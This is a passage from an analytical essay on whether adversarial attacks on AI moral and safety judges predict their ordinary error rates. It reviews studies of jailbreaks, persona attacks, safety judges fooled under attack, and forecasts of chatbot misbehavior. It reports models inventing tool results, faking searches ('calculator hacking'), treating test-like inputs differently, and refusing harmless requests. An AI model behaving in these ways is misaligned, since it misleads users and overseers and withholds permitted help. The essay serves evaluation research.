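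Chun found that 12 of the 13 judges that looked aligned at the median had an orientation gap in at least one category. Among closed models, the gaps were concentrated in politics. The count may overstate the problem, because each judge had about 50 chances to show a gap. If each category had an independent 5% chance of a gap, 92% of judges would have at least one, which matches the observed 12 of 13. The direction of small weights is also hard to estimate reliably.

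Chun found these gaps by sorting existing comments into categories and checking each category separately. A developer could do the same with a judge's ordinary inputs and would also learn how often each category occurs. But annotators may well disagree about politics, and the human weights combine their ratings, so some of the gaps could reflect that disagreement.

### Changes that leave the human verdict alone

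These doubts do not apply to the many searched failures in which the optimizer changes the wording but not the moral content, as several studies have done. People who condemn the manager for hiding the overdose will still condemn him when twenty random letters follow the sentence, so the judge's change from "wrong" to "acceptable" is an error by any threshold.

A pair of this kind can expose an error even when people are divided about the case. Let x and x′ be two versions for which the human reference has the same value h. The judge's two scores can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from h:

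|J(x) − J(x′)| ≤ |J(x) − h| + |J(x′) − h|

At least one of the scores must therefore be wrong by half the difference or more. If the letters move the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9, at least one of the two scores is 0.4 or more away from h, whatever h is. Raters only have to confirm that the change is morally irrelevant, which seems much easier than settling the moral question. In the 2026 study, two experts checked the details added to 30 of the cases and agreed almost completely that they made no moral difference.

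When "dosage variance" replaces "overdose", a higher score from the judge is less clearly an error, since the milder phrase might soften people's verdicts too. A researcher could test this by giving the two versions to separate groups of raters, with the same explanation of the facts. If people's approval rose from 0.05 to 0.15 while the judge's score rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the change in people's verdicts would explain only a small part of the judge's increase. This test takes far more labeling than checking random letters, so the searched failures that are easiest to confirm as errors tend to be those that ordinary users are least likely to produce.

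## Whether judges that resist attack also err less on ordinary cases

A developer choosing among ten moral judges may not be able to afford labels for thousands of ordinary inputs, but could spend less money by attacking all ten and keeping the one that resists best. This would be sound if judges that resist attack also tend to make fewer ordinary errors, which is the ranking sense of "predict". Taori and colleagues found that, among image classifiers, resistance to attack had almost no correlation with performance on new photographs after they controlled for ordinary accuracy. Few researchers have measured both kinds of error in the same moral judges, but several published tables contain enough data to compare at least part of the two rankings.

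Suppose n judges take two tests, and let d be the difference between a judge's places in the two rankings. The rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

with a small correction for ties. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The rank correlations below follow from the studies' published tables, but the researchers didn't report them.

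### Accuracy under attack and accuracy lost

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested six models on the normal ETHICS test and on a "hard" test, which is the adversarially filtered part of the data. The scores below are averages over the five parts of ETHICS. They look low partly because three parts give credit only when a model answers every example in a related group correctly.

| Model | Normal test | Hard test | Points lost |
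|---|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | 33.5% | 22.2% | 11.3 |
| GPT-3 | 39.3% | 32.3% | 7.0 |
| BERT-base | 51.6% | 24.0% | 27.6 |
| BERT-large | 56.1% | 27.7% | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.0% | 44.1% | 23.9 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 71.0% | 47.9% | 23.1 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.83. Only GPT-3 is out of order, and it saw a few examples in its prompt while the other models trained on ETHICS. This looks like good evidence that the two kinds of error go together, but a high correlation is almost guaranteed here. Let a be a judge's ordinary accuracy and l the accuracy it loses on the harder test, so that its score there is a − l. Even if a and l are unrelated, the ordinary (not rank) correlation between a and a − l is

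σₐ / √(σₐ² + σₗ²),

where σₐ and σₗ are the standard deviations of a and l across judges. If accuracy varies twice as much as the loss, the correlation is 0.89, although judges that make fewer ordinary errors are no better at resisting the harder test.

When the models are ranked by points lost, the more accurate ones tended to lose more, and the rank correlation between high accuracy and a small loss is −0.43. But this measure has the opposite fault, because a judge that was hardly better than guessing has little to lose. A developer who doesn't know the judges' ordinary accuracy might still use their accuracy under attack as a rough substitute. It is less useful for finding out whether resistance adds anything to a known ordinary accuracy, because it mostly repeats the result of the ordinary test.

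The ETHICS figures are also old, and the hard test only loosely resembles an optimizer's search, because its examples were selected from an existing set, without searching for each judge's own mistakes.

Thomas and colleagues provide a more recent comparison. They gave ten prompts to four language models, and each prompt can count as a separate judge. Besides the normal ETHICS items, they used 200 pairs in which a small edit either reversed the correct verdict or left it unchanged. In one pair, putting shampoo in someone's coffee becomes putting sugar in it.

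Within each model, prompts that did better on normal ETHICS items also tended to do better on the edited ones, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.86. This is partly because two long prompts that made the model work in several stages did badly on both. Without them, the correlations range from 0.36 to 0.72. With one of these two prompts, which asked the model to correct its own answer, Claude Sonnet 4 got 65.3% of the original items in the pairs right and 74.0% of the edited ones. Measured by the drop in accuracy from original to edited items, this combination is the most robust judge in the study, although it is one of the least accurate.

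Nobody searched for edits that would fool a particular judge, and the edited items also came from ETHICS, so these correlations are close to what we would get by measuring ordinary accuracy twice. Thomas and colleagues also tested the same prompts on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model help with something harmful. The link disappears there, with rank correlations between ETHICS accuracy and resistance to jailbreaks of −0.30 for GPT-4.1, 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4, −0.33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

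The jailbreak test adds an adversary, but it also changes the task from judging an action to refusing a request. A prompt can increase refusals without improving moral verdicts. The prompt that made Claude refuse 95% of the harmful requests also made it refuse 32.5% of the harmless ones.

### A model trained to be moral

Judges differ for many reasons, and a correlation can't separate them. Making one model more resistant and seeing whether its ordinary errors change is more informative. Singh (2026) did this with three language models in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*. The models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version of the training, another language model scored the moral quality of each player's reasoning, and the score counted towards the player's reward.

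Singh then gave the models 30 scenarios with four possible actions each. Every action had a score from 0 to 1 for faults such as harm, deception and selfishness, where lower is better. The attacks were five fixed instructions, such as telling the model to adopt an amoral persona. Degradation is the average rise in the score under these attacks.

For the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, training cut degradation from 0.162 to 0.031, but accuracy on 200 ordinary ETHICS items fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. The 95% intervals for degradation are well apart. Those for accuracy overlap slightly (71.8% to 83.2% before training, 59.7% to 72.7% after), but a standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.01. Singh also repeated a variant of the training that included attacks, using five random seeds, and accuracy again fell by about ten points. The lost accuracy came from changed verdicts, since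 nearly all the trained model's answers were still readable as a yes or a no.

So a developer who chose the 27B model that better resisted these attacks would have chosen the one that made more errors on ordinary verdicts. The smaller models don't show this reversal. For Gemma-2-9B, degradation fell from 0.180 to 0.061 and ETHICS accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.5%, a gain well within the margin of error. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy stayed at 62.5% and degradation fell from 0.046 to 0.027, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

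Even at 27B, the reversal depends on comparing two different tasks, since degradation measures the model's choices and ETHICS accuracy measures its verdicts. Without an attack, the trained model's choices were slightly better than the untrained model's, at 0.032 against 0.048. The attacks had little effect on the ETHICS verdicts. Averaged over the five attacks, the untrained model got 76.9% right and the trained model 69.2%. The trained model therefore made better choices and the untrained model gave better verdicts, whether or not they were under attack. However, the author annotated the scenarios, and two versions of one model are too few to show that this holds generally.

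Resistance doesn't seem to require such a large loss of accuracy either. Singh extracted a single vector from the difference between the internal activity of trained and untrained models. Adding this vector to the untrained model's activity reduced degradation from 0.173 to 0.054, while ETHICS accuracy fell only to 74.5%. At half the strength, degradation was 0.107 and accuracy remained at 78.0%. Singh chose the vector's strength by comparing results, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic. Still, they suggest that most of the accuracy lost in training was a side effect, and that much of the resistance is specific to persona instructions. A judge could become better at ignoring personas and still approve the memo about the "dosage variance", which doesn't contain one.

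### Resisting one attack and yielding to another

The developer assumes that the attacks will produce one ranking of the judges. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt this. The researchers asked 23 vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, whether the behavior in 2,566 captioned real-life scenes was morally wrong. They then applied five kinds of pressure that left the moral situation the same. On average, the models changed their verdicts 40.3% of the time.

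Three of the attacks used text. The first added an invented cultural or historical background, the second supplied the opening of the model's answer, and the third had a user repeatedly insist that the model was wrong. InternVL3.5-14B was the worst of the 23 models at resisting invented background, changing 63.4% of its verdicts, but the best at resisting a supplied opening to its answer, changing 4.9%.

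This model is an extreme case of a wider pattern. Across all 23 models, resistance to invented background had a rank correlation of −0.54 with resistance to an insistent user and −0.24 with resistance to a supplied beginning. The correlation between resistance to a supplied beginning and resistance to an insistent user was 0.38. The exact values are uncertain because the models come from only a few families and related models tend to behave alike, but I see no evidence here of a general ability to resist attack.

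The negative correlation also limits what the attacks could reveal about ordinary errors. Three rankings of the same judges can't have just any combination of correlations. If two of them have a correlation of c with each other, and both have the same correlation q with a third, then

q² ≤ (1 + c)/2.

Across these models, resistance to invented background and resistance to an insistent user have a correlation of c = −0.54. They therefore can't both have a correlation above 0.48 with ordinary accuracy, whatever the models' ordinary error rates are. To find out which attack better predicts ordinary accuracy, a developer would need the ordinary labels that the attacks were meant to replace.

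Liu and colleagues measured how often a model changed its verdict. A change rate alone can't show whether resistant models make fewer errors on ordinary cases, because a model that judged every act wrong would never change its verdict. Some models in the study may well have resisted attack without being accurate. Two small models from the older LLaVA family hardly responded to misleading text or symbols placed in the picture, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the models' limited ability to understand pictures. For the same reason, these models would probably miss a wrong that only the picture shows.

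### Four safety judges

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges, which decide whether a chatbot's response is harmful. The test set had 100 responses, half of them harmful. The paper reports the judges' error rates on these responses in their original form, after another language model retold each one as a story, and under attack. A person who relabeled the stories without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed with the original label every time, so any increase in errors on the stories comes from the judges' sensitivity to style.

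The table gives each judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful responses that it passes as safe. The last column gives each judge's highest rate across three attacks.

| Judge | Original | Story style | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA Guard | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

From best to worst, the judges rank LLaMA Guard, WildGuard, HarmBench, ShieldGemma on story style, and HarmBench, LLaMA Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard under the worst attack. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0. If we instead rank the judges by how much their error rates rose from the original, it is −0.4.

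WildGuard did best on the original responses, but under the worst attack it classified every harmful response as safe. HarmBench resisted attack best, but it missed 36% of harmful responses in story style, three times as many as WildGuard. Error rates on the original responses had a rank correlation of 0.8 with error rates in story style, which made them a better predictor than resistance to attack.

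These results are fragile because the attacks were fixed templates, and nobody searched for each judge's own weaknesses. When Eiras and colleagues used a longer version of one attack on HarmBench, its false negative rate rose to 0.94. Putting that figure in the table changes the rank correlation from 0 to 0.2, and the correlation for increases from −0.4 to 0.4. This comparison is unfair to HarmBench, since the other judges didn't face the longer version, but it shows how much the ranking depends on the attacker's effort. A stronger search might bring every judge close to 1.00, as the trained attacker did with some reward models. The developer would then have to rank judges by how much effort each attack took.

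The harmless change is also only a stand-in for ordinary use, where few harmful responses are stories and the responses change as new models write them. With 50 harmful responses, each one moves the rate by 0.02, so LLaMA Guard and WildGuard differ by only five responses in story style.

False negative rates also leave out harmless responses that a judge calls harmful. A judge that calls everything harmful has a false negative rate of zero in every column, so judges that differ only in strictness could produce a strong but useless correlation. Accuracy on all 100 responses counts both kinds of error, and by that measure the rank correlation between story style and the worst attack is about −0.3.

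### How many judges a useful test would need

Four judges are too few to establish a pattern for judges in general. They can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly about one time in 24. If the measured correlation were 0, a common approximation would give a 95% interval of roughly −0.96 to 0.96, so nearly any true correlation would be compatible with the result.

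The same approximation indicates how many judges would be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of r at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh r)²

judges, where arctanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For r = 0.5 this gives 29, and rank correlations need slightly more, so about 30 judges would do. For r = 0.3 it gives 85.

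These numbers assume that both tests rank the judges accurately. Errors in either test weaken the correlation that a researcher sees:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between judges. If it is 0.7 for both tests, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.35, and detecting it takes about 62 judges.

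Measuring error rates reliably on ordinary inputs takes many labels. Suppose one judge errs on 5% of ordinary inputs and another on 7%. Telling them apart with the same 80% chance takes about 2,200 labeled inputs for each judge if the two samples are separate. Fewer may be enough if both judges answer the same inputs, and the same labels can be used for all the other judges. The attacks need fewer labels when their changes to the input obviously don't affect the correct moral verdict, but running a search against each of 60 judges still takes a lot of computation.

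A researcher could easily get more judges by varying the prompt, as Thomas and colleagues did to make 40 combinations of prompt and model. But judges built from the same model share many of its errors, so 40 combinations provide less evidence than 40 unrelated judges would.

### Training for stability under paraphrase

The best evidence for a link comes from reward models. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained one to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase, then tested it on other kinds of change. Let R(x, y) be the model's score for an answer y to a prompt x, s the score in the training data, and y′ a paraphrase of y. The training minimized the average of

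(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))².

The first term makes the scores match the training data, and the second penalizes any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. The weight α was normally 10. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a standard model with only the first term.

The test used pairs of answers from RewardBench, in which one answer is better, and altered them in up to 28 ways. Some changes occur in ordinary use, such as typos or speech-to-text errors. Others were more contrived, such as adding irrelevant text with an instruction to ignore it. All were meant to preserve which answer was better. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the standard model and the second for the model trained on paraphrases.

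| Type of question | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Points lost under changes other than paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 90.5% | 78.3% / 82.6% | 15.9 / 8.3 |
| Hard chat | 70.6% / 66.4% | 54.1% / 57.7% | 17.1 / 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6% / 78.9% | 75.3% / 73.1% | 9.1 / 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 84.9% | 65.9% / 69.1% | 21.9 / 16.6 |

The training used only paraphrases, but the model also became more stable under changes as different as typos and irrelevant instructions. These weaknesses must therefore have something in common, at least in this model. This fits the view that one cause can produce both contrived and ordinary failures. The vision-language models, by contrast, could resist one attack and fail under another. But Wu and colleagues changed a single model, while Liu and colleagues compared models that differed in many ways, and a shared cause can exist within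 each model without determining how the models rank against each other.

The more stable reward model was also more useful. Wu and colleagues used it for best-of-64 sampling, and in another test they trained a language model on the answers chosen this way. In every setting, it led to the better answer more often than the standard reward model did, in up to 59% of comparisons. Another language model judged the answers, so people might not have agreed. Both tests also selected strongly for high scores, so they may be better evidence about errors under optimization pressure than about the errors of a judge that gives one verdict on each case it receives.

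On unaltered questions, the stable model was less accurate in all four categories, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. If those questions represent ordinary use, training for stability made ordinary errors more common. Wu and colleagues argue that scores on the original benchmark partly reflect overfitting, and that accuracy on altered questions better indicates quality in real use. RewardBench's mathematics questions support their argument, because the correct answers always appeared in one format and the incorrect answers in another. Swapping the formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. A model that stopped relying on the format would do worse on the original questions without making more errors in real use, where correct answers come in many formats.

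This explanation is plausible for mathematics, but it doesn't account for the results on safety, the category closest to moral judgment. There the stable model was less accurate on altered questions too. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained no safety questions. The model may also have stopped using some cues that were helpful, as calm wording is for a judge that reads mostly routine office correspondence.

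Wu and colleagues also compared seven existing reward models of the same general type. The model with the highest accuracy on unaltered questions lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, which they take as a warning that the standard benchmark may not rank reward models correctly. But it kept first place under the other ten, and it would have done so under only about four if the changes had shuffled the models at random. This is weak evidence, because the changes aren't independent of each other, but it suggests that accuracy on unaltered questions partly predicted accuracy on altered ones.

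Whether training on paraphrases would help a moral judge with the memo depends on who writes them. A language model asked to rephrase "the manager hid the overdose from the family" will probably keep the word "overdose" or use a close synonym. A judge trained to score those versions alike might still approve of "dosage variance". If the training set also included paraphrases by people who write such notices for a living, the judge would learn to score the blunt and official versions alike, and the labels on the blunt versions would push both scores towards "wrong".

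## Whether searched failures can be turned into an error rate

A developer who has picked a judge can't work out how many mistakes to expect from it by counting the failures a search finds. Suppose two judges each get 400 of 1,000 searched items wrong. All 400 failures are official notices like the memo, and both judges get every such notice wrong. One judge advises members of the public, and such notices make up 0.001% of what it receives. The other screens letters for a chain of care homes, where they make up 1%. In a million ordinary cases, the first judge will make 10 errors on these notices and the second will make 10,000.

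The two judges could even be copies of the same model. The count of 400 also depends on how many such notices the searcher tried. Trying 900 would have turned up 900 failures without changing what users experience.

### What it takes to weight a search

Statisticians correct for lopsided sampling of this kind with importance weighting. Let Q(x) now be the probability that the search produces item x, whether or not the judge gets it wrong, with P(x) as before. After n searched items x₁, …, xₙ, the estimated divergence rate is

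P(E) ≈ (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] · 1(xᵢ ∈ E),

where 1(xᵢ ∈ E) is 1 if the judge gets the item wrong and 0 otherwise. A failure counts for more if users produce it more often than the search does, and for less if they produce it less often.

In the example, notices make up 40% of the searched items. If the search and the users produce the various notices in the same proportions, each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.4 for the adviser and 0.01/0.4 for the screener. Multiplying these weights by 400/1,000 gives the correct error rates, 0.001% and 1%. But the developer had to know how common the notices are in ordinary use to calculate the weights, and knowing that is nearly the same as knowing the error rate.

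With a real optimizer, we usually know neither probability. We can't say how likely the next message is to be the exact text of the memo, and even a log of a million messages might not contain it. A language model can give the probability that it would write the text itself, but not the probability that a care home would. Q(x) is also hard to calculate. An optimizer may make hundreds of edits, each depending on how the judge scored the last one, and we would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of edits that ends in the same text.

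The formula also works only if the search can produce every failure that users can. A search that only appends letters can't produce the memo, so Q is zero for the memo. A very small Q is almost as bad. Suppose that notices cause errors on 1% of ordinary inputs, but the search produces a notice only once in 100,000 tries. Each notice found would have a weight of 1,000. About 99% of searches with 1,000 tries would find no notice and put this part of the error rate at zero, while most of the rest would find one and put it at 100%. The average over many searches would be the correct 1%, but no single search would give a figure close to that.

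### Searches that allow the calculation

Weighting works for some searches. In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) looked for small shifts of a photograph, such as five pixels across and five down, that would make an image classifier mislabel it. They did not shift photographs the classifier already got wrong, and they assumed that a shifted photograph is as likely to occur as the original. The weight then depends only on how many originals end up as the same image after the search. In an example with 16 equally likely points, the search moves two correctly classified points onto a misclassified neighbor. The neighbor's probability rises from 1/16 to 3/16, so its weight is 1/3.

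On average, the weighted result equals the ordinary error rate, and it varies less from sample to sample than a plain count of test errors does. However, the method still needs a random sample of ordinary photographs, because the search starts from one. It was used to check whether classifiers had become fitted to a popular test set, and there was no sign of this in the two designs tested. The assumption about frequency is also hard to apply to text. A photograph shifted by five pixels may be about as common as the original, but "dosage variance" is surely much rarer than "overdose".

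Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found a way to avoid calculating P(x). They tested agents that had learned to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated human body standing. They could generate as many ordinary starting conditions as they liked, but running the agent from each one took a lot of computing time. So they trained a predictor f(x) to estimate the chance of failure from a starting condition x. Since the finished agents almost never failed, they trained it mainly on runs of earlier, weaker versions.

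To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions from P and kept each with probability √f(x). The conditions they tested therefore followed

Q(x) = P(x)√f(x) / Z,

where Z is the average of √f over ordinary conditions. The weight P(x)/Q(x) is then Z/√f(x), and the unknown P(x) has cancelled out. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as f is never zero where failures can happen.

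This method needed 750 runs to estimate the driving agent's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid agent, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000. The method also helped to rank agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, and 36 of them never failed in a long series of random tests, so random testing could not rank those 36. Weighted testing picked out a version that was more than three times as reliable as a typical choice from random testing.

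They also tried the simplest kind of search, rerunning the conditions that had caused failures during training. For the median humanoid agent, this found a failure after about 10,000 runs, compared with 110,000 for random testing. But one of the agents had learned to handle all the conditions that had made it fail in training while still failing in others, so rerunning the old conditions would have given a failure rate of zero.

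Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, brought weighting to language models. They pointed out that any method of searching for bad behavior can yield a probability, provided that the ratios P(x)/Q(x) can be calculated. One of their methods adapts an algorithm that attackers use to find prompts that break a model's safety training. It replaces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and over many steps visits inputs in proportion to

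P(x) · exp(s(x)/T),

where s(x) is the model's score for the unwanted output and T sets how much the score matters. Most attacks pursue only the score, but this search also prefers inputs that are likely to occur.

The targets were single tokens that small models output at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Wu and Hilton established the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. The weighted searches gave better estimates than either random sampling or a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity on random inputs without looking for failures.

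But each token in the inputs was drawn independently, so P(x) was the product of known token frequencies. Tokens in real messages depend on one another, so P(x) can't be calculated this way. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) lists the same need for exact input probabilities as a weakness of these searches. It adds that for the rarest outputs, the searches often find no input that triggers the output, which makes the estimate zero.

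We can sometimes estimate how often a failure occurs even when a search finds no examples. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers. So how hard a failure is to find can be almost unrelated to how often it occurs.

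More recent work has had success with outputs, because a language model computes the probability of everything it writes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model would answer a given question harmfully. They sampled answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weighted each one by its probability under the original model relative to its probability under the less safe version. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. An estimate for one question may not hold for a similar one, since rewording a question with no intention of fooling the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If a judge's verdicts vary from one run to the next, the same method could measure how often it approves the memo, but not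 how often such memos arrive.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

A developer who can't obtain the probabilities can still try to learn from experience how search results relate to error rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), which OpenAI released in June 2026, comes closest to testing this directly. It compared two ways of forecasting how often a new chatbot would misbehave, one using prompts chosen because they had caused failures and the other using ordinary conversations.

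In the replay method, the researchers took a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write its own. Another language model checked these replies for 20 categories of misbehavior, from harassment to inventing search results. The researchers used the share of replies in each category to forecast its rate after release, then measured the actual rate by running the same checks on the new model's real conversations. The study covers four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

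The comparison method used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These existed for nine of the 20 categories. If a new model failed on more of a category's prompts than its predecessor did, the method predicted that this kind of misbehavior would become more common.

Across three releases, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases for which both methods gave a forecast. The selected prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of them, and the replayed conversations in 12. Part of this gap comes from three extremism cases that the prompts missed because no model failed on any of them and the score stayed at zero. Without those cases, the prompts were right in 7 of 10 and the replays in 9. In the 14 cases where the actual rate changed less, the prompts did slightly better, with 9 correct predictions to the replays'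 8.

The results on these prompts therefore gave some indication of whether one model would do worse than another. A score of zero shows only that the model handled those prompts, as with the humanoid agent that had learned to handle its old failures.

### From a failure count to a forecast

To turn the prompt scores into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

log q = α log x + β.

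Here x is the share of the category's prompts on which a model failed, q is the rate of that misbehavior in real use, and α and β are constants. They first added half a failure to each count, because zero has no logarithm. They then fitted the constants to three earlier models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2) and used them to forecast GPT-5.4's q from its x. This is a fair attempt at what a developer with a set of searched failures would want to do, since it estimates from past experience the weights that nobody can calculate.

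The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. All columns except the first column of figures give replies per 100,000.

| Category | Failures on selected prompts | Forecast from prompts | Forecast from replay | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
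| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

The raw scores do not predict the size of the rates in real use. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content, yet in real use it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violence. Across all nine categories, however, the order of the scores roughly matched the order of the real rates, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

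The fitted line corrected much of the mismatch. For violence and self-harm, the prompts gave a better forecast than the replays. In other categories, the line predicted poorly. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 16 times higher. For sexual content, the three earlier models had failed on 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9% of the prompts, and their actual rates were 69.4, 53.0 and 88.7 per 100,000. The more a model failed on the prompts, the lower its actual rate, so the fitted line sloped downwards. GPT-5.4 failed on slightly more prompts than any of them, so the line predicted a low rate, but its actual rate was the highest so far.

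The line has two constants, so when it is fitted to only three earlier models, one odd result can change its slope a lot. A developer with 20 earlier models might get a much better forecast if the prompts and traffic stayed the same for all of them.

The replay forecasts gave the actual count a higher probability than the prompt forecasts did in six of the nine categories. The average difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and it should be interpreted cautiously because the team changed the forecasts twice after GPT-5.4's release. With the forecasts made before the release, p was 0.13. The team then made the replays more realistic and revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes, which lowered p to 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected an error that had weakened the prompt forecasts, which raised p to 0.047. They don't treat the final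 result as confirmatory.

### Where the replays went wrong

Replaying ordinary conversations did less well against a forecast that takes much less work, which is to assume that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. Across all 20 categories, the replays were no more accurate on average than this forecast (p = 0.66). They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less.

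Individual forecasts varied widely in accuracy. GPT-5.2 misstated or invented the results of its tools in 65 replies per 100,000. The replays predicted that this rate would rise to 198 for GPT-5.4, and it rose to 207. The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted a fall from 11 cases per 100,000 to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

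To locate the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on a sample of its own real conversations. Any forecast error then splits into two factors:

forecast / actual = (forecast / replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations / actual).

The first factor compares different conversations using the same model and replay software, so it measures how much users' requests had changed. The second measures how faithfully the replay reproduces real use, since its conversations come from the same period and only the setting differs. Most of the largest errors came from the setting. If the replay had reproduced the setting perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The two factors can partly cancel, so a good forecast doesn't prove that both are close to 1.

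A moral judge should be easier to replay than a chatbot with a browser. If it reads one text and returns one verdict, there is little to reproduce besides the instruction and the text. But Williams and colleagues used a language model to identify misbehavior both before and after release. Its mistakes would affect both the forecast and the rate measured after release, so the two could agree even if both were wrong. People would have to check a moral judge's verdicts, and if errors occur 35 times in 100,000 inputs, they would have to label about 286,000 inputs to collect 100 errors. If the judge errs as often as Delphi did on its held-out examples, about 1,400 would be enough, and the developer would hardly need a forecast.

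The study also measures what a chatbot does, whereas a test of moral judges would measure whether their verdicts match people's. OpenAI evaluated its own method with its own graders, on conversations that outsiders can't inspect, although it did report the unfavorable results.

The selected prompts came from real users rather than an optimizer, so they should resemble ordinary use more closely than the output of most attacks, and the search that found them drew on P. If even these prompts were a poor guide to rates, I would expect strings of random letters to be a worse one. However, an optimizer run on the new model would find that model's current failures, whereas the selected prompts were ones on which earlier models had failed.

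A model may also notice that a test is artificial. GPT-5.2 classified 99% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A general-purpose language model acting as a moral judge might be more careful with items that look like tests, so its failures on them could understate its errors in ordinary use. Making searched inputs resemble real ones might help.

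### The same test on public conversations

Most people who want to test a judge have no private logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the replay with about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to WildChat, a public collection, in 2023 and 2024. They tested five OpenAI models, and 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Within each category, the rank correlation between the models' forecast and actual rates averaged 0.57.

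The forecasts were much worse for six categories that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. Few people used chatbots that way when volunteers were contributing to WildChat. In the main paper, which covers three of these models, the typical error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. So an outside sample of ordinary inputs, even an old one, can be a usable substitute for a developer's own, but only for the kinds of use it contains. Testing a judge on forum disputes might measure its error rate on those disputes well but leave its error rate on care-home notices unknown.

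Sheahan and Carroll also report the best evidence so far that models rank similarly under deliberate search and in ordinary use. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehavior such as deception. The rank correlation between the eleven models' WildChat results and their Petri scores was 0.97.

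This correlation is far stronger than those among safety judges and moral prompts, but Sheahan and Carroll are unsure what it means. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs serious misbehavior. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as giving in to users too readily, in which case both tests measured nearly the same thing. The models were also released at different times, and newer ones tended to do better on both tests. Any two measures that improve with time will correlate in such a group, even if neither helps a developer choose between two models released in the same month.

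### Extrapolating from the riskiest ordinary inputs

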